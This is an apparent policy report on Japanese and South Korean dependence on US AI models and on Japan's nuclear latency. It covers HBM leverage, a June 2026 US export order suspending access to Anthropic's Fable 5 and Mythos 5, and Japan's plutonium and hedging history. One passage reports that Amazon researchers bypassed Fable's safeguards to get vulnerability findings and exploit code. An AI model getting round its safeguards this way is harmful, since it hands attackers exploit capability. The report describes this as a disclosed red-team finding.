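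South Korea also reduced its dependence, though unevenly. Its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020, as Korean companies such as Soulbrain supplied more of it. Japanese photoresists were much harder to replace. Korean chipmakers bought more from Belgium, where a Japanese company had a joint venture, and the American company DuPont agreed to make them in South Korea, but Japan remained the main source. Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had permanently lost much of their Korean business by the time relations improved under a new Korean president and Japan lifted the restrictions.

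Japan had itself faced a supply restriction in 2010, when China held back rare earths during a dispute over islands. Japan then funded mines elsewhere, built up stocks and found ways to use less, and over the next decade it cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. In both cases the buyer reduced its dependence without eliminating it. A supplier that uses its leverage therefore tends to weaken it, most quickly where the product is easiest to copy.

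### What withholding HBM would cost

HBM is far harder to copy than hydrogen fluoride. A new factory takes years to build, and processor companies have to test each new kind of memory carefully before relying on it. Samsung and SK hynix hold four-fifths of the HBM market. If both stopped deliveries, production of new AI processors could eventually fall by nearly that much, depending on how much HBM was in stock and how much more Micron could make.

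A supplier could hold up hardware worth many times as much as the HBM it withheld. Each of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs has eight stacks of HBM, which would cost about $4,400 at the price of about $550 a stack reported in late 2025. That would be less than 2% of the roughly $285,000 per GPU in South Korea's frontier budget, and less than 5% even if memory prices tripled.

But the ratio overstates South Korea's bargaining power, because its companies earn a large part of their income from this memory. HBM provided about 40% of SK hynix's DRAM revenue by late 2024, and American customers accounted for more than 60% of the company's total revenue that year. Nvidia would lose more in dollars, but SK hynix might well be in greater danger as a company. South Korea's tax revenue would also fall with SK hynix's profits.

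Washington could also retaliate by stopping American engineers from servicing Korean chip factories, refusing licences for the Korean plants in China, or delaying shipments of the GPUs that South Korea needs for its own AI programme. It could also raise tariffs or withdraw some of its troops from South Korea. SK hynix can't run its factories for long without American equipment and support, so a real embargo would probably leave both sides unable to make AI processors, and South Korea would still depend on the United States for its defence.

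Seoul would also have trouble carrying out the threat. The government doesn't own Samsung or SK hynix, and both have contracts to honour and shareholders who want them to sell. The government could try to use export controls, but it would be asking the country's most valuable companies to give up their best customers for a diplomatic goal. Their rival Micron would benefit, and if only one of the two Korean companies stopped selling, the other would too.

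A complete embargo therefore seems implausible, except perhaps if the United States had already abandoned South Korea. South Korea could more plausibly delay approving the transfer of its memory technology to factories in the United States, or give its own AI companies priority when memory is scarce. These steps would still annoy the US government, but they would be easier to reverse and would give American buyers less reason to look for other suppliers.

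Seoul may gain more from promising to supply HBM than from threatening to withhold it. The United States would value guaranteed deliveries for its frontier projects, particularly during a shortage, and SK hynix and Samsung would like the long contracts. South Korea could renew the guarantees each year for as long as Washington provided access to US models. Each side would then have something to withhold if the other broke the agreement. Japan could do much the same with photoresists, which are difficult to stockpile because they spoil within months.

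## How dependable access to American models has been

If Japan and South Korea forgo developing frontier AI, they will still want to use it, and would mostly use American models. How safely they could rely on those models depends on the kind of access they have.

Japan and South Korea have two kinds of access to American models. Commercial access is open to any paying customer, on terms that the company sets and can change. Vetted access is for models that a company thinks are too dangerous to sell openly, so it chooses the users, sometimes with its government's approval. The two countries do not have assured access, which neither the company nor its government could withdraw at will. In June 2026 a US order ended both commercial and vetted access to two of the most capable models in one evening.

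### The June 2026 suspension

The American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, in April 2026. Because this ability could help attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic kept the model off general sale and offered it through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own systems.

South Korea wanted to join Project Glasswing. Its science ministry met Anthropic in May, but the White House opposed expanding the programme, the Korean outlet Digital Today reported. Anthropic still added about 150 US and foreign organisations on 2 June. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*, they reportedly included Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom, and the ministry took part through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles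 cyber incidents.

A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only trusted Glasswing partners could use it. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive required it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

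According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could demonstrate the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, although it says testers at the Commerce Department agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

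A South Korean company may also have contributed. According to the Washington Post's account, relayed in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later disclosed about 50 more, including a Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites Wired, which identified the company and reported that Anthropic had revoked its access at the White House's request some days before the order.

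SK Telecom denies having ties to China. It had seven employees there in 2024 and earned about $1.9 million, but its parent, SK Group, has large Chinese investments through other companies, including SK hynix.

Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports that the order cut off KISA, SK Telecom and Samsung, which had received access only that month. Their losses were probably small. If Wired is right, SK Telecom had already lost its access. The Korea Times (2026) had reported that KISA would get the older Mythos Preview, which was not one of the two models Anthropic named in its statement. The Korean participants were also not yet actively using the model.

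Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic was training a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working out with the government how to extend access to them.

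Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out that the department can restrict access again whenever it thinks fit. OpenAI was affected that month as well as Anthropic, because government concerns forced it to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

### How Seoul and Tokyo responded

Two days after the order, a South Korean science ministry official said the government was still verifying the facts and discussing its response. That strongly suggests Washington had not warned Seoul.

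Ha Jung-woo, until recently the president's senior secretary for AI, wrote that such a thing could happen at any time, so South Korea should keep cooperating with other countries while building up its own capabilities. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, thought replacing the leading models with Korean ones would be extremely difficult. He wanted South Korea to use its strength in chips to become a trusted partner with continued access.

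Lim is probably right about the difficulty, but the suspension gives little reason to rely on chips. Samsung and SK hynix had both invested in Anthropic and supplied the AI industry with memory, yet the order exempted neither. If Seoul wants its chips to protect its access to models, it will probably have to write that into an agreement beforehand.

In July, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced a state AI model for cybersecurity (Park, 2026, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*). Developers would train existing Korean models further on security data and examples of vulnerabilities, and public bodies would start using the result before the end of the year. This is a quick and fairly cheap way to get a fallback, but it seems unlikely to match Mythos because the underlying models are so far behind.

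Bae expected governments to tighten their control of frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He also warned that China might eventually close its open models.

South Korea still expanded its use of American AI. Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, while Fable and Mythos were still offline, and signed a memorandum of understanding with the science ministry. Naver, game company Nexon and IT services firm LG CNS were expanding their use of Claude at the time, according to Shin, a reporter for the Korean news outlet Edaily. In September, the Financial Services Commission relaxed its rules on separating financial companies' internal networks from the internet so that more companies could test frontier models for security work, according to its *Temporary Easing of Network Separation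 Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026).

Japan mainly looked for more American suppliers. Its government and largest financial institutions had obtained access to Claude Mythos, and in June Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama announced that the banks Mizuho, MUFG and SMBC were eligible to use advanced AI tools, including Google's. According to Amari (2026), in *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense*, OpenAI had also promised some banks GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its model for security work. After the June order, the newspaper Nikkei reported that the government was increasing its contact with OpenAI and Google.

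Having several suppliers would protect Japan fairly well if Washington suspended one company's models. It would help much less if Washington restricted frontier models in general, because all three companies are American.

In November, after a wave of cyberattacks, Japan announced an emergency package that included AI and cyber rescue teams (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). The government also decided to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software vulnerabilities (iTnews, *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*).

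Data on vulnerabilities may be easier to get than the models that find them. Nobody can use a list of known flaws to discover new ones, so Washington has less reason to worry about sharing it. Washington also cannot take back a list that Japan already has. But American companies are unlikely to examine the software that a Japanese bank or railway wrote for itself, and Japan would depend on them to keep sending new lists.

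Google has gone further by offering Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early use of Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a cybersecurity model. The offer, described in Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*, also includes a tool that helps repair faulty code. The Japanese telecoms company NTT has developed its own AI for finding vulnerabilities, according to News On Japan's *NTT Develops Proprietary AI to Detect Software Vulnerabilities*. Companies normally have to send their source code away for this kind of analysis, so a domestic tool might appeal to those with secrets to protect, even if it is less capable.

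### What Washington had already promised

In October 2025, well before the order, the United States signed Technology Prosperity Deals covering AI with both countries. In the agreement with Japan, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), the two governments "intend to" promote exports across the full range of Japanese and American AI technology, including hardware, models and software.

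The same list of intentions includes rigorously enforcing existing measures to protect technology and strengthening measures for critical and sensitive technologies. The United States could therefore argue that restricting Fable and Mythos was consistent with the memorandum. In any case, the memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations and commits no money. Either side can end it, by default with 180 days' notice, but it doesn't entitle Japan to any notice before Japan loses access to a model.

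South Korea's deal is similar. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) says that the United States and South Korea will coordinate AI exports and strengthen technology protection. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* adds that the plans include "trusted exports across the stack" and enforcement of controls on computing. The summaries don't mention keeping a model available.

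In *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (McKenzie, 2025), former State Department official Cole Donovan said that neither deal is an international agreement in the formal legal sense. He thought they could still lead to significant cooperation with enough support, though perhaps not for years. The US–Korean working group for carrying out the deal first met in April 2026, two months before the suspension.

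Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, comes closer to a promise of access. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 with the United States, Australia, Israel, Singapore and Britain (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”*, 2025). The declaration, attached to the ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), encourages partnerships in several technologies, including "frontier foundation models", and says that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of technology behind the AI economy.

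The word "endeavour" commits signatories only to try, and the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner. It has no procedure for complaints and doesn't require the United States to consult anyone before cutting off access. It also supports cooperation to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access". The promise applies to every signatory, so Japan and South Korea have also said they will try to supply what they make. The European Union and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the United States was restricting their access to frontier models.

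### How much should the episode worry an ally?

The order was arguably not about allies. It followed a report of a security flaw, lasted 18 days and ended once Anthropic had a fix. Americans also lost access to both models. The rule about nationality may simply reflect the Commerce Department's legal powers, which cover exports but do not obviously extend to recalling software from American customers.

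But a rule about nationality is an odd response to a weakness in Fable's safeguards, which an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, which did not have those safeguards and was available only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. The department began restoring access with American organisations. The Post's account, in which officials had lost confidence in how Anthropic managed access, would explain all this better. Even if Washington had no wish to punish its allies, it probably saw them as part of the problem, because a model might leak to China through their companies.

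How Washington made the decision may matter more than why to a government considering giving up its own frontier models. There is no sign that Washington consulted Tokyo or Seoul. The European Union, which had gained access to Mythos earlier in June after weeks of talks, also lost it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile, but predicts that many allies will welcome the reversal. In October, the White House reportedly restricted Britain's early access to new models for safety testing. Britain's AI minister said the country would keep this access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

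The suspension did little harm partly because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it, and users could go back to older models. A bank that had built its operations around one model for several years would have a much harder time. If Japan and South Korea had also stopped developing their own large models, they would have fewer alternatives at home.

The suspension is weak evidence that Washington would deliberately deny AI to its allies, but much better evidence that it can do so overnight without breaking any promise to them. Access has remained uneven since then. In September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but again limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

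### Terms that would make access more secure

Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers in June but could not, so any useful guarantee of access has to bind the US government as well as the company.

A notice period would be a modest improvement. Even 30 days would give a ministry time to move its work to another model and to argue against the decision. But Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for emergencies, and it treated the June case as one. It would also be reluctant to let a user keep using a model if it suspected that user of passing secrets to China. The two sides might agree that the United States could suspend access immediately in an emergency, provided that it explained its reasons within a few days and the suspension lapsed unless a senior official renewed it. That would have helped in June, but it would not stop a president who was determined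 to cut off access.

A treaty could make such terms binding and would carry more weight than the Prosperity Deals, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. It would probably also have an exception for national security, the very reason Washington would want to cut off a model. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on Korean cars, citing security, despite its free trade agreement with South Korea.

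An American statute might be easier to get. Anthropic itself has called for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe models, and Congress could add a duty to consult allies, much as it has attached conditions to troop cuts in South Korea. But a later Congress could repeal the statute, and Japanese and Korean citizens don't vote in American elections.

Local hosting, where the model runs in a data centre in the ally's own country, is becoming more common. Katayama thought Google had an advantage because it has data centres in Japan. In South Korea, the American start-up Reflection AI and the retail group Shinsegae plan a 250-megawatt data centre, which the Trump administration has praised as a success for its AI export programme, according to The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026). But an American company that hosts a model in either country still has to obey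 a US government order to turn it off.

Having a local company run the model would help more, though American law could still reach it. The letter that ended the June controls said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Re-export means sending an item from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfer means passing it to a different user within one. Under controls like these, a Japanese operator that already had the weights might need American permission to give them to another Japanese company. The operator could keep running the model even if ordered to stop, but would be unlikely to try if it relied on American chips and customers.

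The ally could instead ask for escrow, where a neutral party holds an encrypted copy of the weights and releases it if the United States cuts off access without an agreed reason. This would be the strongest protection against an outright breach but also the hardest to negotiate, because Washington would be most likely to suspend a model it considered dangerous, and would then be least willing to let a copy be released. Someone would have to decide whether a suspension was justified, and the United States would have to authorise the release in advance so that the release did not need a new export licence. The copy would also need regular updates, because models can be replaced quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within three months.

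Japan or South Korea might benefit more from an unconditional copy of a somewhat older model than from a disputed claim to the newest one. The older model would have been good enough for much of the work that the June order interrupted, because Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable in Amazon's tests. It would be less useful for defending a power grid against attackers with a newer model.

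## Japan's nuclear capability without nuclear weapons

If Japan gave up frontier AI in return for American models, it would be relying on a US promise instead of its own technology. It has done much the same with nuclear weapons since the 1960s. But it has also kept, with US agreement, civil nuclear plants and materials that would help it build weapons if it changed its mind.

### Latency, hedging and recessed deterrence

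Nuclear latency means having the materials, facilities and skills to make nuclear weapons without having the weapons. The term describes capability regardless of intent, so a country that enriches uranium only to fuel its reactors is latent even if nobody in its government has ever considered building a bomb.

Nuclear hedging is latency that a government maintains deliberately, as insurance or for bargaining power. The usual definition, published by the political scientist Ariel Levite in 2003, is a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, the option to build nuclear weapons within a few weeks to a few years. Showing that a government is hedging therefore requires evidence of its intentions, such as an internal document or a spending decision that makes little sense on energy grounds.

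A state with a recessed deterrent has done much of the work on the weapon itself but has not deployed it, and expects rivals to hold back because they know it could finish quickly. India was in roughly this position before its 1998 tests. It had exploded a device in 1974, and by about 1990 it could probably have assembled a few weapons from parts it had already made.

Japan clearly has a latent nuclear capability. It doesn't seem to have a recessed deterrent, because there is no public evidence that it has ever built weapon components. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Nuclear Future* (2009), Japan also appeared to lack expertise in bomb design, reliable delivery vehicles, an intelligence programme to protect and conceal a project, and somewhere to test. Japan has since ordered hundreds of long-range cruise missiles, so the point about delivery is weaker now. It is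 much harder to determine whether Japan is hedging.

### The promise and the secret studies

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. That December, Eisaku Sato, Japan's new prime minister, told the American ambassador that if others had nuclear weapons it was only common sense to have them oneself. A few weeks later President Johnson assured Sato that the United States would protect Japan.

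In December 1967 Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. Early the next year he presented these commitments, known as the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, as one part of a four-part policy that also included nuclear disarmament, reliance on the American nuclear deterrent, and the development of civil nuclear energy. The lower house endorsed the principles in 1971, but parliament has never made them law.

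Between 1968 and 1970 the cabinet's intelligence office quietly paid a small group of academics to examine whether Japan could and should build nuclear weapons. They reported that a few plutonium bombs would be fairly easy to make, but a force that could reliably reach its targets would be much harder. They also concluded that the weapons would not make Japan safer, because a handful of bombs could destroy the narrow strip of coast where much of its population and industry was crowded, and because a Japanese arsenal would alarm its neighbours and damage relations with Washington. Yasuhiro Nakasone, who ran the Defence Agency in 1970, later recalled another study, which estimated that building the weapons would take five years and cost 200 billion yen, but found nowhere in Japan to test them.

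In an internal paper of September 1969, Foreign Ministry planners wrote that Japan should not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, but should keep the economic and technical potential to make them and resist interference with that potential. The paper is probably the best single piece of evidence that Japan has hedged, but it was a planning document rather than a cabinet decision, and it doesn't show that anyone built a plant because of it.

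Japan signed the NPT in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Some conservatives wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and the nuclear industry feared that inspectors would treat it more strictly than its European competitors. The government won over the left by insisting that the Three Non-Nuclear Principles were not negotiable. It reassured others by negotiating better inspection terms and by obtaining a statement from President Ford in 1975 that the US defence commitment covered nuclear as well as conventional attack.

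### Permission to reprocess

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium. Japan has little fuel of its own and planned to use the plutonium in a new kind of reactor that would produce more fuel than it consumed. But separated plutonium can also go into a bomb, as India showed in 1974.

In 1977 Japan was about to start up its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. That April President Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing at home, and he wanted other countries to hold back too. The fuel at Tokai had come from the United States, so Japan needed American consent to reprocess it under the two countries' nuclear agreement. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda's government replied that the plant was vital to Japan's energy supply and that the NPT, which Japan had just ratified, protected its right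 to civil technology.

The two sides compromised that September. Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years, about a quarter of what the plant could in theory handle in that time. Japan postponed a facility that would have produced pure plutonium oxide and later adopted a process that mixes the plutonium with uranium. The mixture is harder to use in a weapon, although a state with a chemical plant could separate out the plutonium again. The United States then extended the permission several times.

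The dispute shows how a state can accept a limit on a technology without stopping work on it. Carter had wanted to discourage reprocessing altogether, but he let Japan run its plant in return for a smaller quantity, a safer product and a requirement that Japan seek US approval again. Japan was an important ally with a large nuclear industry and a good record on inspections, and an outright refusal would have made the treaty less attractive to other countries that the United States wanted to join.

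Japan disliked having to ask for American consent, since no utility can plan a fuel programme around permissions that last a year or two. A new agreement, in force from July 1988, gave that consent in advance for 30 years for reprocessing and the use of plutonium at listed plants. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent in exceptional cases, for instance if it saw a serious new risk of proliferation.

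The agreement's initial 30-year term ended in July 2018. It now continues without a fixed term, and either government can end it on six months' notice. Japan's position is therefore less secure than it was, and Washington's ability to withdraw its permission gives it some influence even if it never does so. Ending the agreement would not free Japan to use American material as it liked, because the main controls would still apply. As the 2018 date approached, US officials reportedly pressed Japan about the size of its plutonium stock, and that July Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing it.

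### What the plutonium figures mean

Every year, Japan's Cabinet Office publishes how much separated plutonium the country owns. The table converts the weights in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) into "significant quantities", the unit used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material. One significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for losses during production.

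| Location, end of 2025 | Separated plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9,911 | about 1,240 |
| Britain | 21,693 | about 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | about 1,600 |
| Total | 44,392 | about 5,550 |

Nine countries take part in an international scheme for reporting civil plutonium. Of those without nuclear weapons, only Japan has more than a trivial amount on its territory. Germany reported none for the end of 2024, and Switzerland reported less than 2 kg.

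The figure of 5,550 overstates the number of bombs Japan could make. More than three-quarters of the plutonium is in Britain and France, which would be very unlikely to hand it over for weapons. Most of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium in powder or finished fuel, so Japan would first have to separate the two and turn the plutonium into metal. The IAEA assumes that a state could convert such material into weapon parts in one to three weeks, but only if it had already built the necessary workshops and prepared the bomb's other components.

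Only about 67% of the plutonium in Japan consists of the isotopes that fission most readily. Weapons designers prefer material that is over 93% plutonium-239, because other isotopes give off heat and stray neutrons that make a bomb harder to design and less predictable. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, so the lower quality would make a bomb harder to build but would not rule one out.

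Japan used to keep material much better suited to weapons at a research facility. In 2014 it agreed to send several hundred kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium from the facility to the United States, and the shipment was complete by 2016. A government that highly valued a quick route to the bomb would surely have tried to keep this material.

The total excludes roughly 200 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel in Japan, which Japan could use only after reprocessing. It also does not indicate how likely inspectors are to notice missing plutonium. In June 2026 the IAEA again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

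The amount of plutonium in Japan rose by 1.3 tonnes in 2025. The increase was reactor fuel that a French plant had made from Japanese plutonium and shipped to the Takahama power station. Japan did not separate any plutonium that year or use any in a reactor.

### A reprocessing plant that has not opened

Japan cannot currently reprocess fuel on an industrial scale. The Tokai plant is being dismantled, and its much larger successor at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, is still under construction, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*. Construction began in 1993, and the plant was supposed to open in 1997. In 2024 its operator announced the 27th delay, which moved completion to the year ending in March 2027. A Japan Times article of September 2026, reposted as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance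 on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), still found no clear path forward for the reprocessing policy.

At full capacity, Rokkasho could process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and separate 7 or 8 tonnes of plutonium, or nearly 1,000 significant quantities. The government persists with the scheme even though Japan has few reactors that can burn the plutonium and the fast reactor meant to make it worthwhile failed.

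The need to store spent fuel explains a good deal of why Japan continues reprocessing, though hedging is another possible reason. Cooling pools at Japanese power stations held about 15,400 tonnes of spent fuel in December 2025 and were nearly 80% full, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*. Aomori agreed to take fuel on the understanding that the Rokkasho plant would reprocess it, and could insist on sending it back if the government cancelled the plant. The pools might then fill up and force reactors to close, so even a government with no interest in weapons could find it very hard to stop reprocessing.

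### Why Japan has not built the bomb

The simplest explanation is that the United States made a Japanese bomb unnecessary. The timing fits, since Sato obtained Johnson's assurance before announcing the Three Principles, and parliament ratified the NPT after Ford repeated it. The academics who advised against a bomb also assumed that American protection would continue. In a survey by ROLES, a University of Tokyo research programme, most respondents still thought the United States was likely to intervene if North Korea, Russia or China attacked Japan.

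But South Korea also had an American guarantee, and it started a weapons programme when US troops began to leave. Japan had its own shock in 1971, when Nixon announced an opening to China without consulting Tokyo, but it did not start a weapons programme. The guarantee may have been necessary for Japan's restraint, but it was probably not the only cause.

Anti-nuclear feeling is an obvious possible explanation for Japan's restraint. Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack, and in 1954 fallout from an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and set off a mass petition movement. Politicians have had to take public feeling into account ever since, but it is less clear that they shared it. Sato privately called the Three Principles "nonsense", and in 1969 his government secretly agreed that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency.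 Public opinion seems to have restrained Japan's leaders mainly by making a bomb politically dangerous.

Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, puts more weight on institutions and argues that too many organisations can block a major change in Japanese nuclear policy. They include the industry ministry, which sets overall energy strategy, and in practice the utilities and the governors of prefectures with nuclear sites. A Belfer Center summary of the argument contrasts Japan with India, where a newly elected prime minister could decide in secret in 1998 to end decades of nuclear ambiguity and build an arsenal.

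This theory also explains Rokkasho, since organisations that can stop the government from turning a civil programme into a military one may also be able to stop it from closing the programme down. Hymans argues that the policy has become more entrenched as the number of such organisations has grown. But there were fewer of them in the 1960s, when Japan made its basic choice, which makes that choice harder to explain this way. Vetoes that work in peacetime might also fail in an emergency, such as an American withdrawal from the region.

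Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) argues that leaders who stay in power by expanding trade and attracting investment have good reason to avoid nuclear weapons, which would alarm their trading partners and investors and invite sanctions. Leaders who depend on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose. Japan's postwar governments built their economic strategy around exports, and the country's reactors run on imported uranium that suppliers could cut off or demand back. The theory is less able to explain why South Korea, which was also building an export economy in the 1970s, tried to get a bomb.

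Levite and others regard Japan as a leading example of hedging. On this view, civil nuclear plants let the government keep the option of a bomb open, with tolerable drawbacks, and put off deciding whether to build one. In *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, Samuels and Schoff dispute the idea that a national "nuclear allergy" makes a change of course virtually impossible, and write that Japanese strategists have long been ambivalent about nuclear weapons. They also point out that parliament added a reference to national security to the basic atomic energy law in 2012, although the law still restricts nuclear energy to peaceful purposes.

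Hughes, in *Why Japan Will Not Go Nuclear (Yet)*, agrees that Japanese leaders have kept the nuclear option open by making sure that the constitution and other laws don't seriously prevent them from building a deterrent. But Hughes doubts that Japan has carried out a hedging strategy. Officials may like having the option without having organised policy around it.

A state that could build a bomb can ask for concessions in return for not doing so. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe argues that this works best with a moderate capability, because other states won't believe the threat if the capability is too small, or the promise to stop if it is too large. Japan's long delay over the NPT looks like mild bargaining of this kind. The Tokai dispute is a weaker example, because Japan seems to have relied on its value as an ally and its rights under the treaty, and had no need to hint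 at a bomb.

These explanations are mostly compatible. The American guarantee made a bomb less useful to Japan, while trade and public opinion added to its drawbacks. Once Japan had decided against a bomb, a growing nuclear bureaucracy made the decision hard to reverse. Hedging better explains why some officials were glad to have the plants than why Japan built them. On the public evidence, Japan is a latent nuclear state with some hedging in its thinking, but calling the whole fuel programme a hedge would go too far.

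### Takaichi and the ban on introducing weapons

Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, wants to revisit the principle that bars other countries' nuclear weapons from Japan. She did not intend to drop the pledges against possessing and producing nuclear weapons, according to a China Daily report on the start of the debate. She worries that the ban could keep out American ships carrying nuclear weapons and so weaken the deterrent that protects Japan.

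During the Cold War, a secret understanding between Japan and the United States let nuclear-armed American ships use Japanese ports despite the ban. A Japanese Foreign Ministry panel confirmed this in 2010. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a hostile column from China's state news agency, Xinhua, cites the same finding. The issue lost most of its practical importance after 1991, when the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines.

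Japan's ban on letting nuclear weapons into the country is becoming a practical issue again because the United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for use at sea. The missile is expected to have a range of 2,000 to 2,500 km and enter service after 2032, and submarines carrying it might call at the US base in Yokosuka, according to a Mainichi newspaper report relayed in Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). According to the same report, the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in the governing coalition, called in June for a "realistic review" of the ban, and a party source said the prime minister's office had asked the party to go further than Takaichi's own party could.

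In public Takaichi has been more cautious. In Nagasaki in August, on the anniversary of the bombing, she said that the government still upheld the three non-nuclear principles but refused to speculate about the wording of its new security documents, according to *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press Regarding Her Attendance*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. By October she was telling parliament that there was "still room for discussion" on that wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

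The government now seems likely to keep all three principles and add an exception for emergencies. *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026), a report from the news agency Jiji, traces the idea to Katsuya Okada, foreign minister in a centre-left government in 2010. Okada told a parliamentary committee that if Japan's security depended on a temporary visit by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it, stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. Writing this into the national security strategy would make Okada's reluctant answer official policy, but it would change the substance less than the headlines suggest.

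As of 6 December 2026 the government had not made a final decision but planned to do so by the end of the year. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported that Takayuki Kobayashi, the ruling party's policy chief, said that day that the exception remained an option. Two opposition parties wanted to keep the principles unchanged. Local assemblies had sent parliament's upper house nearly 300 statements supporting the principles in about a year. Ministers may also delete a mention of the principles from the arms export policy, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).

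Most polls favour the status quo, by margins that depend on the question.

| Poll | Question | For the status quo | For change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiji, December 2025 | Review the principles, especially the ban on introduction? | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| Jiji, January 2026 | Should Japan possess nuclear weapons? | 62.6% | 16.7% |
| Japan Association for Public Opinion Research, June–July 2026 | Uphold the principles? | 76% | Not reported |
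| NHK, July 2026 | Defend the principles? | 59% | 33% |

The Jiji figures come from Jiji Press' *60 Pct in Japan Oppose Possessing Nuclear Weapons* (2026), and the 76% figure comes from Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) relayed the poll by NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Support was lowest in the poll that asked specifically about the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, and a quarter of its respondents took neither side. Yet 77% of respondents to the public opinion association's survey opposed letting the United States station nuclear weapons in Japan, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2026). People may well see a visit by a nuclear-armed ship during a crisis as different from permanently basing nuclear weapons in Japan.

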